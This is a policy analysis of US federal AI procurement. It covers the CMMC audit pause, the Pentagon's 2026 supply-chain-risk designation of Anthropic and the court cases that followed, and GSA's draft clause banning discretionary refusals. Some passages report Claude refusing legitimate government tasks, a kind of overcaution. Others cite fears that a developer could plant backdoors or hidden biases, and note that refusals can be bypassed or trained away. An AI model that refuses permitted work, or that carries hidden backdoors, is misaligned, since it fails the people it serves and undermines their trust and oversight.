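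Self-reported scores can be far from accurate. The defense contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, and an outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. The company corrected its score in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million in a case that its head of security had brought as a whistleblower.

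These settlements punish a few companies years after the fact, and they depend heavily on insiders who come forward. They don't help an agency that is signing a contract determine whether the company's score is true.

### The audits and their suspension

In response, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020. Under CMMC, Pentagon-approved private assessors would check companies that handle the more sensitive information. Writing the rules took more than five years, and the final rule that put the program into contracts appeared in the Federal Register (2025) in September 2025. Phase one, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began that November. Phase two would have required outside audits for many contracts from November 10, 2026.

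Demand for audits far exceeded supply. CyberSheath estimated in 2025 that 270 of the 80,000 contractors that needed a CMMC certificate had one. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended phase two of CMMC. According to the War Department (2026), its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited prohibitive costs for small businesses and said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the cost of compliance for small businesses at over $7 billion.

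Companies still had to meet the security standard, pass the applicable terms to subcontractors and were accountable for false self-assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DoD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (2026). However, the Pentagon told its officials to remove outside-audit requirements from solicitations and existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). The government went back to relying on self-assessments, with some audits by its own staff.

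More than 1,100 contractors and other interested parties responded to the Pentagon's request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Those who would have paid for the audits were the most likely to respond. Cyber AB, the accreditation body for the assessors, objected in its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* that self-attestation had already been tried and had failed. Cyber AB has a financial stake, since its assessors lose work under the pause, but the MORSECORP case and the survey figures support its objection. By late October, a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term fixes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

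An AI clause that relied on outside evaluators would probably face the same bottleneck. Security auditors have a fixed list of 110 requirements to check, while evaluators of AI models are still working out what to test. Hosted models also change faster than company networks, and Davies complained that CMMC focused too much on assessments at a single point in time.

### AI in the fiscal 2026 defense act

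Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then build the framework into its contracting rules and CMMC, so that it covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). The Pentagon must also weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). About seven months after the law passed, the Pentagon suspended the part of CMMC that would have required outside assessors to check compliance.

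Section 1513 is about protecting models from attacks, such as the theft of their weights. Like the supply chain laws, it does not require a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Another provision, Section 1533, relates more closely to AI safety in the wider sense. It sets up a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models. Lawfare warned that, because the department's leadership puts speed first, the result might be "less safety-oriented than its statutory text suggests".

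Section 1532 of the act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, or AI companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that contractors may not use these tools either, though the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* advises subcontractors to expect to certify compliance and notes that the scope of the ban on "successor AI" is uncertain.

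That uncertainty matters because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. Other companies have built products on them, so a contractor that never dealt with DeepSeek could still be using its models. Still, unlike the OMB memos, the ban covers the AI that contractors choose for themselves.

### Whether buying rules can make AI safer

Well before Biden's order, legal scholars proposed using procurement to govern AI. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that an agency that buys a machine learning system also buys the policy choices in its design, usually without the public deliberation that a written rule would get. David Rubenstein, in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), wanted the acquisition rules to make officials examine these risks before they buy, partly because federal demand would make vendors compete on trustworthiness.

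*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) compares the Biden and Trump memos on agencies' use of AI and stresses "intermediate instruments", the tools that turn broad principles into working procedures. Contract terms are one example. A contracting officer can do little with the principle that AI should be safe, but can write into a solicitation that the vendor must supply its red-teaming results, and check on delivery that it did so.

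The practical case for setting AI safeguards through federal contracts is that the government, as a customer, can set conditions without a new licensing law and can demand documents that a developer would not publish. Developers also tend to sell the same model to everyone, so if an agency's testing uncovers a way to extract dangerous information and the developer fixes it in the model itself, private customers benefit too. Private customers got no comparable benefit when the government removed Huawei routers from its offices.

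The objections to relying on purchasing memos are at least as strong as the arguments for it. A new president can withdraw a memo as easily as an executive order, as happened with M-24-18. Developers have little reason to spend money on an elaborate testing program for a rule that may not survive the next election. A statute would be more stable, although CMMC suggests that even a requirement backed by Congress can stall over cost.

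As a customer, the government also has mixed motives. It wants capable tools quickly and cheaply, and a safeguard that protects the public may get in the way of what an official wants to do. People whom an unsafe model might harm are not parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. The 2025 order on "woke AI" raises another concern because it used the same kind of contract terms to influence what models say about race and politics.

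Compliance costs could also reduce the number of companies that bid. Large developers already run red-teaming programs and can supply the paperwork, while a small company might give up on federal sales. The Pentagon made this argument about cybersecurity, where it has some force because many of its suppliers are small manufacturers. The argument is weaker for the most powerful AI models, which only a few wealthy companies can afford to train. A safety clause could exempt small models with little loss of protection.

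Procurement seems best suited to getting information from developers and giving agencies the right to test their AI systems. It is a poor substitute for a law that applies to every developer, whoever the customer is.

### An evaluation clause on the chain

Suppose an agency wrote a clause that let a contractor use a model on the contract only if an outside evaluator had tested that version for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of its safeguards. The clause would also require the contractor to report any serious incident within 72 hours. In the chain described earlier, the agency hires an integrator, which rents an AI developer's model through a cloud reseller.

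If the analysis service is commercial, limits on adding terms to commercial purchases could keep the clause out of the first contract. Outside evaluation is not yet standard commercial practice, and an OMB memo is neither a law nor an executive order, though it may implement one. An executive order naming the clause would remove this obstacle if the courts accepted that the Procurement Act allowed it.

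The next obstacle is the integrator's agreement with the reseller. The clause is not on the FAR's list for commercial subcontracts, so the integrator would have to negotiate it. But the integrator probably accepted the same online terms as thousands of other customers, and the reseller has no reason to change them for one customer.

If the developer already pays outside evaluators and publishes their findings, the integrator can meet the first duty by attaching the report, without any amendments. This only works with developers that would have arranged the evaluation anyway. The report also stops being enough once the developer updates the model, which it may do without telling the integrator. The integrator would then have to switch versions, stop work or breach the clause.

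Incident reporting has a different problem because no company has all the relevant information. The developer may see in its logs that someone has bypassed the model's refusals but not know that a federal project uses the model. The integrator may see a wrong answer harm someone but not know why the model gave it. If each company had 72 hours to tell the next one up, a report from the developer could take nine days to reach the agency. The defense cyber clause avoids this delay by having subcontractors report directly to the Pentagon, and an AI clause could do the same.

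If the integrator drops the reseller and downloads an open-weight model, which anybody can copy and run, there is no vendor to sign anything. The publisher probably does not know that the integrator exists. The integrator could pay for an evaluation itself, since outsiders can test open weights more thoroughly than a hosted service. But further training can remove a model's refusals, so if the integrator modifies the model, the evaluator would have to test the modified version. If the clause exempted open-weight models, as M-26-04 does when an agency acquires them under a free license, contractors could avoid the evaluation by choosing one.

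The last difficulty is the phrase "used on the contract." An engineer at the integrator may write some of the project's code with an AI assistant that isn't listed in the proposal. All three OMB memos exempt at least some such use. Covering it would require the integrator to track every AI tool its staff use for the project, which is expensive, and many companies would instead limit everyone to one approved model.

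A workable AI safeguards clause would need an executive order or, better, a statute, a place on the FAR's commercial flow-down list, and direct reporting to the government. It would also need a body that tests each major model once for everyone. The Biden memo took a first step toward this by letting agencies accept test results from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body, toward the vendor's documentation requirements.

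### How much leverage the government has

Federal money is a small part of the leading developers' income. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. If the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling, one such agreement would be worth about 0.1 percent of that revenue a year, and one with each company would be worth 0.2 percent.

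This rough measure leaves out purchases by other agencies and through resellers, the prestige of government work, and the help a developer may want from officials on other matters. Still, the total would have to be many times larger before the threat of losing it could justify a costly change to a model. A developer that disliked a safety clause could refuse federal sales and soon recover the lost revenue from ordinary growth.

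The government has much more leverage through contractors' own use of AI. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much federal contractors spend on AI, but if they accounted for just 5 percent of the two developers' revenue, they would be spending $5 billion a year, 50 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Even a rule that covered only their government projects could influence much of this spending, because a large company would often rather use one approved model for all its work than run two.

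The OMB memos gave up this leverage by exempting incidental use, where much of the spending probably lies. The exemption was reasonable, since agencies did not want to monitor every contractor's ordinary office software. But it meant that even at their strictest, the federal AI rules of 2023 to 2025 covered only a small part of the market. Congress did restrict contractors' own use when it banned DeepSeek, and a similar ban on an American developer would threaten far more of its revenue than losing its government contracts would.

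## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, January to June 2026

In late February 2026 the Pentagon tried to impose a ban of this kind on an American developer. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within a month, government lawyers told a court that contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. By then, agencies and contractors had begun to drop Claude.

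### Claude at the Pentagon before the dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company, according to a ruling quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. That July the Pentagon signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. The military came to rely heavily on Claude. Until early 2026 no other AI system could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

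Much of the public record of the dispute comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March. The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Neither side disputed most of the facts in it. Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in August. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in the other case and described some of the same events quite differently.

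The commercial version of Claude has safeguards in its training, software that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers must accept. Claude Gov had weaker limits. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and its usage policy allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two bans were only written rules, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

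The Pentagon had not treated the bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its records contain no supply chain concern about the company before March 2, 2026.

### The January memo

On January 9, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026). It directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Such a term overrides some safeguards by letting the government use an AI system for any legal purpose, even one the developer's policy prohibits. By contrast, Biden's 2024 purchasing memo had told civilian agencies to consider requiring safeguards.

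The order covered any contract that includes AI services, so it could also affect a prime contractor that uses another company's model. The contractor cannot give the Pentagon rights that the developer has withheld, so it would have to find another model or persuade the developer to waive its usage policy.

The rest of the memo is about speed, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. It tells the Pentagon to put vendors' newest models into use within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. That leaves little time to test each version, yet the Pentagon would soon argue that it could not be sure what a new version of Claude might contain.

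### The talks and the two limits

Before the memo, in fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for military staff that opened on December 9 with Google's Gemini (Arroyo 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

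Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic did not believe Claude was reliable enough to identify a target, decide that it met the rules for an attack and launch the strike, when a mistake might kill the wrong people.

He objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law had not caught up with the technology. Officials may lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, such as public posts and commercial records. An AI system could combine this information into detailed profiles of millions of people, a use few lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the rules. A promise to follow the law would therefore not meet his objection.

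The Pentagon replied that the law sets the limits on the military and that a supplier should not add its own. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted AI for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, according to the website Anti-Abuse. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the disagreement was mainly about who should set the limits. However, unlike a contract, a spokesman's denial does not bind later officials.

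Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4. They exchanged draft contract language, and the tone stayed polite. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and he discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

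### The ultimatum and the posts

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies.

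Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This 1950 law gives the president powers over private companies in the interest of national defense. The second threat implies that the military needs Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the first threat's premise that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use.

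On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current AI can do safely and reliably.

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

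A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He barred every military "contractor, supplier, or partner" from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately, and called the decision final, but Anthropic would still have to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic later pointed out in court that the Pentagon was keeping Claude while forbidding other companies to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

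### The letters and the removal order

The Pentagon completed the paperwork for the designation after the announcement. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* observed that the wording of the post suggested Hegseth had already made the decision. Michael finished a four-page memo justifying the designation on Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3.

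Anthropic received two letters on March 4, both dated March 3. One invoked Section 3252, which is limited to national security systems, and the other invoked the broader Section 4713. Anthropic did not receive the Section 4713 determination itself until March 19, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

Negotiations had not quite ended by the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo. He may have hoped that the designation would push Anthropic into a deal, or he may not have believed that the threat was as serious as he had written. The Pentagon offered Judge Lin no evidence to explain the difference between the memo and the email.

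The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in a memo that Lin dates to March 5 and the D.C. Circuit to March 6. The department had 180 days, until early September, to remove them from all its systems and networks. The memo also applied the prohibition to all contracts with defense companies and told officials to add it to "all current and future contracts". Contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*.

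With no FAR clause yet in place for Section 4713, the Pentagon had to put the ban into contracts itself.

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the two posts and the Section 3252 designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit let the Section 4713 designation stand while it considered the case. On April 17, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rescind the designation, as MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026) reports. The Pentagon refused on June 3, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026).

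The refusal changed little in practice. Both sides still wanted the D.C. Circuit to decide the case, though Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner (Miller 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). As a precaution, Anthropic then filed a second petition against the June decision (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two petitions.

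### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answers

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto". He later testified that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack doesn't have time for such a call. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, similarly wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk).

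Anthropic answered that it had no such control. Its limits were contract terms that it could not enforce through the software, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits. She described the offer Michael complained about as an exception that would have made those limits more flexible. The Pentagon's worry was still reasonable, because officers who intend to honor a contract must decide whether an operation would break it, and the meaning of "lethal autonomous warfare" could be unclear during a battle.

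A second argument concerned the model itself. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The court also noted that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Michael's memo warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" whose maker might hide biases or backdoors in it, or change its behavior during a war.

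Anthropic gave technical evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. The model changes only when a new version replaces it, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version before approving it. One well-documented refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

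The government then narrowed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government later wrote in a filing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Its remaining concern was that Anthropic could secretly build its moral or political judgments into a future version.

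This narrower argument is harder to dismiss, since nobody can test a model in every situation in which it will be used. But it applies to every AI developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box model, so its distrust of the company was the only reason left to single out Anthropic.

The Pentagon based part of that distrust on a question that an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, had asked a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin noted that the record does not show what worried the executive, and that nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon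 that the company had no objection. A company's question about how its product is being used is weak evidence that the company would sabotage it, though the question could reasonably make a customer wonder whether more objections would follow.

Michael also complained in his memo that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government later argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court also identified the company's refusal as the impetus for the decision.

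At the May 19 argument, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, gave the company's broadest answer, that the Pentagon could buy something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied that this would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. This was a real difficulty because the military had been getting Claude through partners such as Palantir. But the Pentagon could have negotiated with those partners to replace Claude, and neither Michael's memo nor Hegseth's letters to Congress explained why ordinary contract measures would not be enough.

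### How far the ban extended

Officials used several documents that covered different things, but the public often treated them as one ban. In court, the government defended only part of what Hegseth had announced.

| Activity | What officials ordered | What government lawyers said in the Section 3252 case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supplies a Pentagon contract | Both letters excluded it | The designation applies only if Anthropic is a formal subcontractor on the specific project |
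| A contractor uses Claude in its Pentagon work | The removal order barred it in all defense contracts | The designation does not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software, even for a national security system |
| A contractor does any other business with Anthropic | Hegseth's post barred it | Contractors may use Claude for other customers, and no statute supports the wider ban |

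Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), which summarizes the briefs and the March hearing, is the source for the first two lawyers' statements in the table and the assurance about other customers. These statements greatly reduced the reach of the Section 3252 designation. For example, an engineering firm that subscribed to Claude like any other customer could use it to write code for a missile system, because the subscription did not make Anthropic a subcontractor on that project. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could still forbid this, but only under some other authority.

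The Section 4713 designation made the middle row of the table less certain. It remained in force after April 8, and MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The engineering firm therefore had an assurance about one designation, but another designation and a removal order suggested the opposite, and few companies would risk a defense contract by relying on that assurance.

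Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic had the weakest legal basis. Taken literally, it would have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon. According to Anthropic's brief, each company owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic's stock through a subsidiary. Amodei said in early March that Section 3252 was too narrow to affect business unrelated to Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. By the summer, the government had conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban and was not defending it.

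But Hegseth did not withdraw the post. At the March hearing, government lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against this part of it and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". The post was still up when Lin ruled in August. She pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce an unlawful ban by quietly giving future work to companies that had complied. A contractor could therefore have a good reason to obey the post even if it knew the post had no legal force.

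Trump's order to civilian agencies was separate. Wiley found that the government had issued neither a FASCSA order against Anthropic nor government-wide instructions for carrying out the president's post.

### How agencies and contractors reacted

Civilian agencies acted without waiting for instructions. On February 27, the day of the posts, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub". On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to use Claude.

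The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access the following week, and DHS officials ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. These agencies were obeying the president, so their conduct is not over-compliance in the usual sense, but it shows how quickly a social media post could get a supplier removed from government systems without the notice or findings that the exclusion laws require. Agencies began restoring access within weeks. The General Services Administration did so on April 3, after Lin's injunction took effect.

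The contractors' reaction is better evidence of over-compliance. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it, and many defense contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which neither Pentagon letter covered. The trade associations' brief in the California case described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", though the associations filed it to support Anthropic.

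Several law firms added to this caution by sending alerts suggesting that Pentagon contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) told clients that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had made the findings that Section 3252 requires. It also said that the government had previously used this provision against Kaspersky and Huawei, but Congress had banned both companies through separate laws, so the comparison made the designation look more established than it was.

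Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the figures, but they are the company's own forecast of its losses without the injunction. Nobody has published a reliable total for the business it actually lost. The government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin discounted those reports because her injunction was already protecting the company.

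Though rough, the estimate shows that the pressure came mainly from the threat to Anthropic's other customers. A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most Anthropic could earn in a year from its own Pentagon agreement.

The split between the courts prolonged the confusion. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that the Pentagon's actions and the April ruling created "substantial business uncertainty" (quoted in WTOP, *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, 2026). Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which has advanced hacking abilities. On April 17, the day Anthropic asked the Pentagon to lift the designation, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports around that time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun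 using the model.

### The rival developers

Other AI companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon planned to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on both its classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February 27 posts.

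The California ruling contains only secondhand descriptions of the terms these companies accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, but he was trying to win a negotiation. Amodei, criticizing a competitor, wrote to his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". If he was right that this layer existed, OpenAI did not hand over a model without safeguards. But his remark does not establish which uses the contract allowed or whether OpenAI could refuse any of them.

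Under Hegseth's January memo, any developer that signed an AI contract after the July deadline would have to accept "any lawful use" language unless officials made an exception. A developer could still train its model to refuse certain requests, but the Pentagon had just cited such training as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company in their personal capacities. A group of 38 people working at major AI companies told Judge Lin that the Pentagon's actions would discourage open professional debate about the risks of AI. The trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment "without any prior findings or process". Anthropic's experience showed that a company that insists on limits in its military contracts could lose commercial customers as well as government sales.

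## The General Services Administration's AI clause, from March 2026

On March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft contract clause that would have given civilian agencies much of what he had demanded for the military. Agencies across the government buy through GSA's catalog contracts, so the clause could have applied to most AI companies that sell to them. It is numbered 552.239-7001 in GSA's supplement to the FAR.

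The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presented the draft as a follow-up to the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, date the first version to January, before the breakup and in the same month as Hegseth's memo on "any lawful use" terms.

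### The March draft

Much of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) deals with data. The government would own whatever its staff typed into an AI system and whatever the system produced. Vendors could not train models on this material and would have to delete it when the contract ended.

The license would give the government an irrevocable right to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, so a vendor that discovered a use it objected to could not withdraw the model before the contract ended. The system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

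That proviso would have treated AI safeguards differently depending on where the developer put them. A ban in a usage policy would have had no force. Vendors would have had to remove filters that sit outside the model and block answers under company policy. Refusals trained into the weights could have stayed, although GSA could have suspended a system until the vendor fixed its "performance issues". The draft therefore gave developers a reason to train limits into the model instead of adding them outside it, even though the Pentagon had just cited trained-in principles as a reason to distrust Claude.

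Suppose a developer's filter blocks questions about growing dangerous pathogens. No federal law requires the filter, so the policy behind it is presumably discretionary. A biodefense laboratory may have good reason to want it off, but the draft would also have removed it from an ordinary office chatbot. The parties to an order could agree to restore it, because GSA let them revise the license and refusal terms by mutual consent. The default would still have mattered, since busy contracting officers seldom reopen standard terms.

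The draft also limited monitoring through an "eyes off" rule, under which people could review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the vendor had to log each review. This protects agencies' confidential work but makes it harder for a developer to notice misuse by a government user. The ban on improving models with government data would probably also have stopped a developer from training against an attack it found in that data.

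The clause gave agencies some useful information about safeguards. Once a contractor identified a change that materially weakened a system's safety guardrails, it had seven days to report the change. It also had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency 30 days with a new major version before retiring the old one. GSA could run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, but it did not have to reveal the tests or share the results, so a developer might not learn enough to fix a failure.

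The clause would override a vendor's commercial terms where the two conflicted. The contractor would have 30 days after award to disclose every AI system it used to perform the contract, including tools it did not deliver to the agency. It would also have to disclose whether anyone had modified those systems to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". That phrase covers the European Union's AI law and, read literally, might cover state rules.

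All of those systems had to be American. OMB's memo M-25-22 had made buying American AI a policy, but GSA turned it into a ban on any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". AI software relies heavily on open-source code with contributors around the world, so few vendors could have complied with the ban as written.

The March draft had no flow-down paragraph. GSA defined a "service provider" as any entity that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract, and made the contractor responsible for the provider's compliance. The draft addressed many duties to "the Contractor and Service Provider", although the provider would not sign the contract. An integrator would have had to get the developer's agreement through private negotiation or accept the risk itself.

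### The case for the draft and the case against it

GSA had planned to put the clause into its catalog contracts in a March or April update. After companies asked for more time, it moved the clause to a later update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In its notice, GSA set a new comment deadline of April 3 and warned that it would not formally respond to comments.

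Companies objected, mostly on commercial grounds, to the draft's breadth, its weak protection for their intellectual property and the open-ended cost of removing a system after a termination. The public had a different stake in the draft, because Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans existed only in a usage policy. The draft would have overridden that ban at civilian agencies too, including those that hold extensive records on ordinary people.

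There is a reasonable case for the clause's ban on refusals. Filters built for the general public can block legitimate government work, such as an investigator's review of evidence of child abuse, and an agency may not want to ask a vendor's permission for each lawful task. But GSA has mostly justified the clause as a way to safeguard government data, which explains the rules on ownership and human review but not the ban on refusals.

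### The June version

On June 17, GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency said it did this because the issue was complex, and that it wanted feedback before choosing between formal rulemaking and a quicker route. It held a listening session in July and took comments until August 3.

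The new version applied only when a large language model would process government data. It excluded models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and those whose role was incidental to the purchase. Letson and colleagues expected disputes over what counts as incidental, because many software companies now sell language model features as extras.

GSA also replaced the single category of service provider with four roles: LLM developer, LLM system operator, LLM system integrator and LLM service provider. It based them on categories in a risk management framework from the government's standards agency, NIST. Each role had its own companion clause, numbered 552.239-7001-1 to -4. The prime contractor had to pass each clause to any company that filled the role, so a company with two roles received two clauses.

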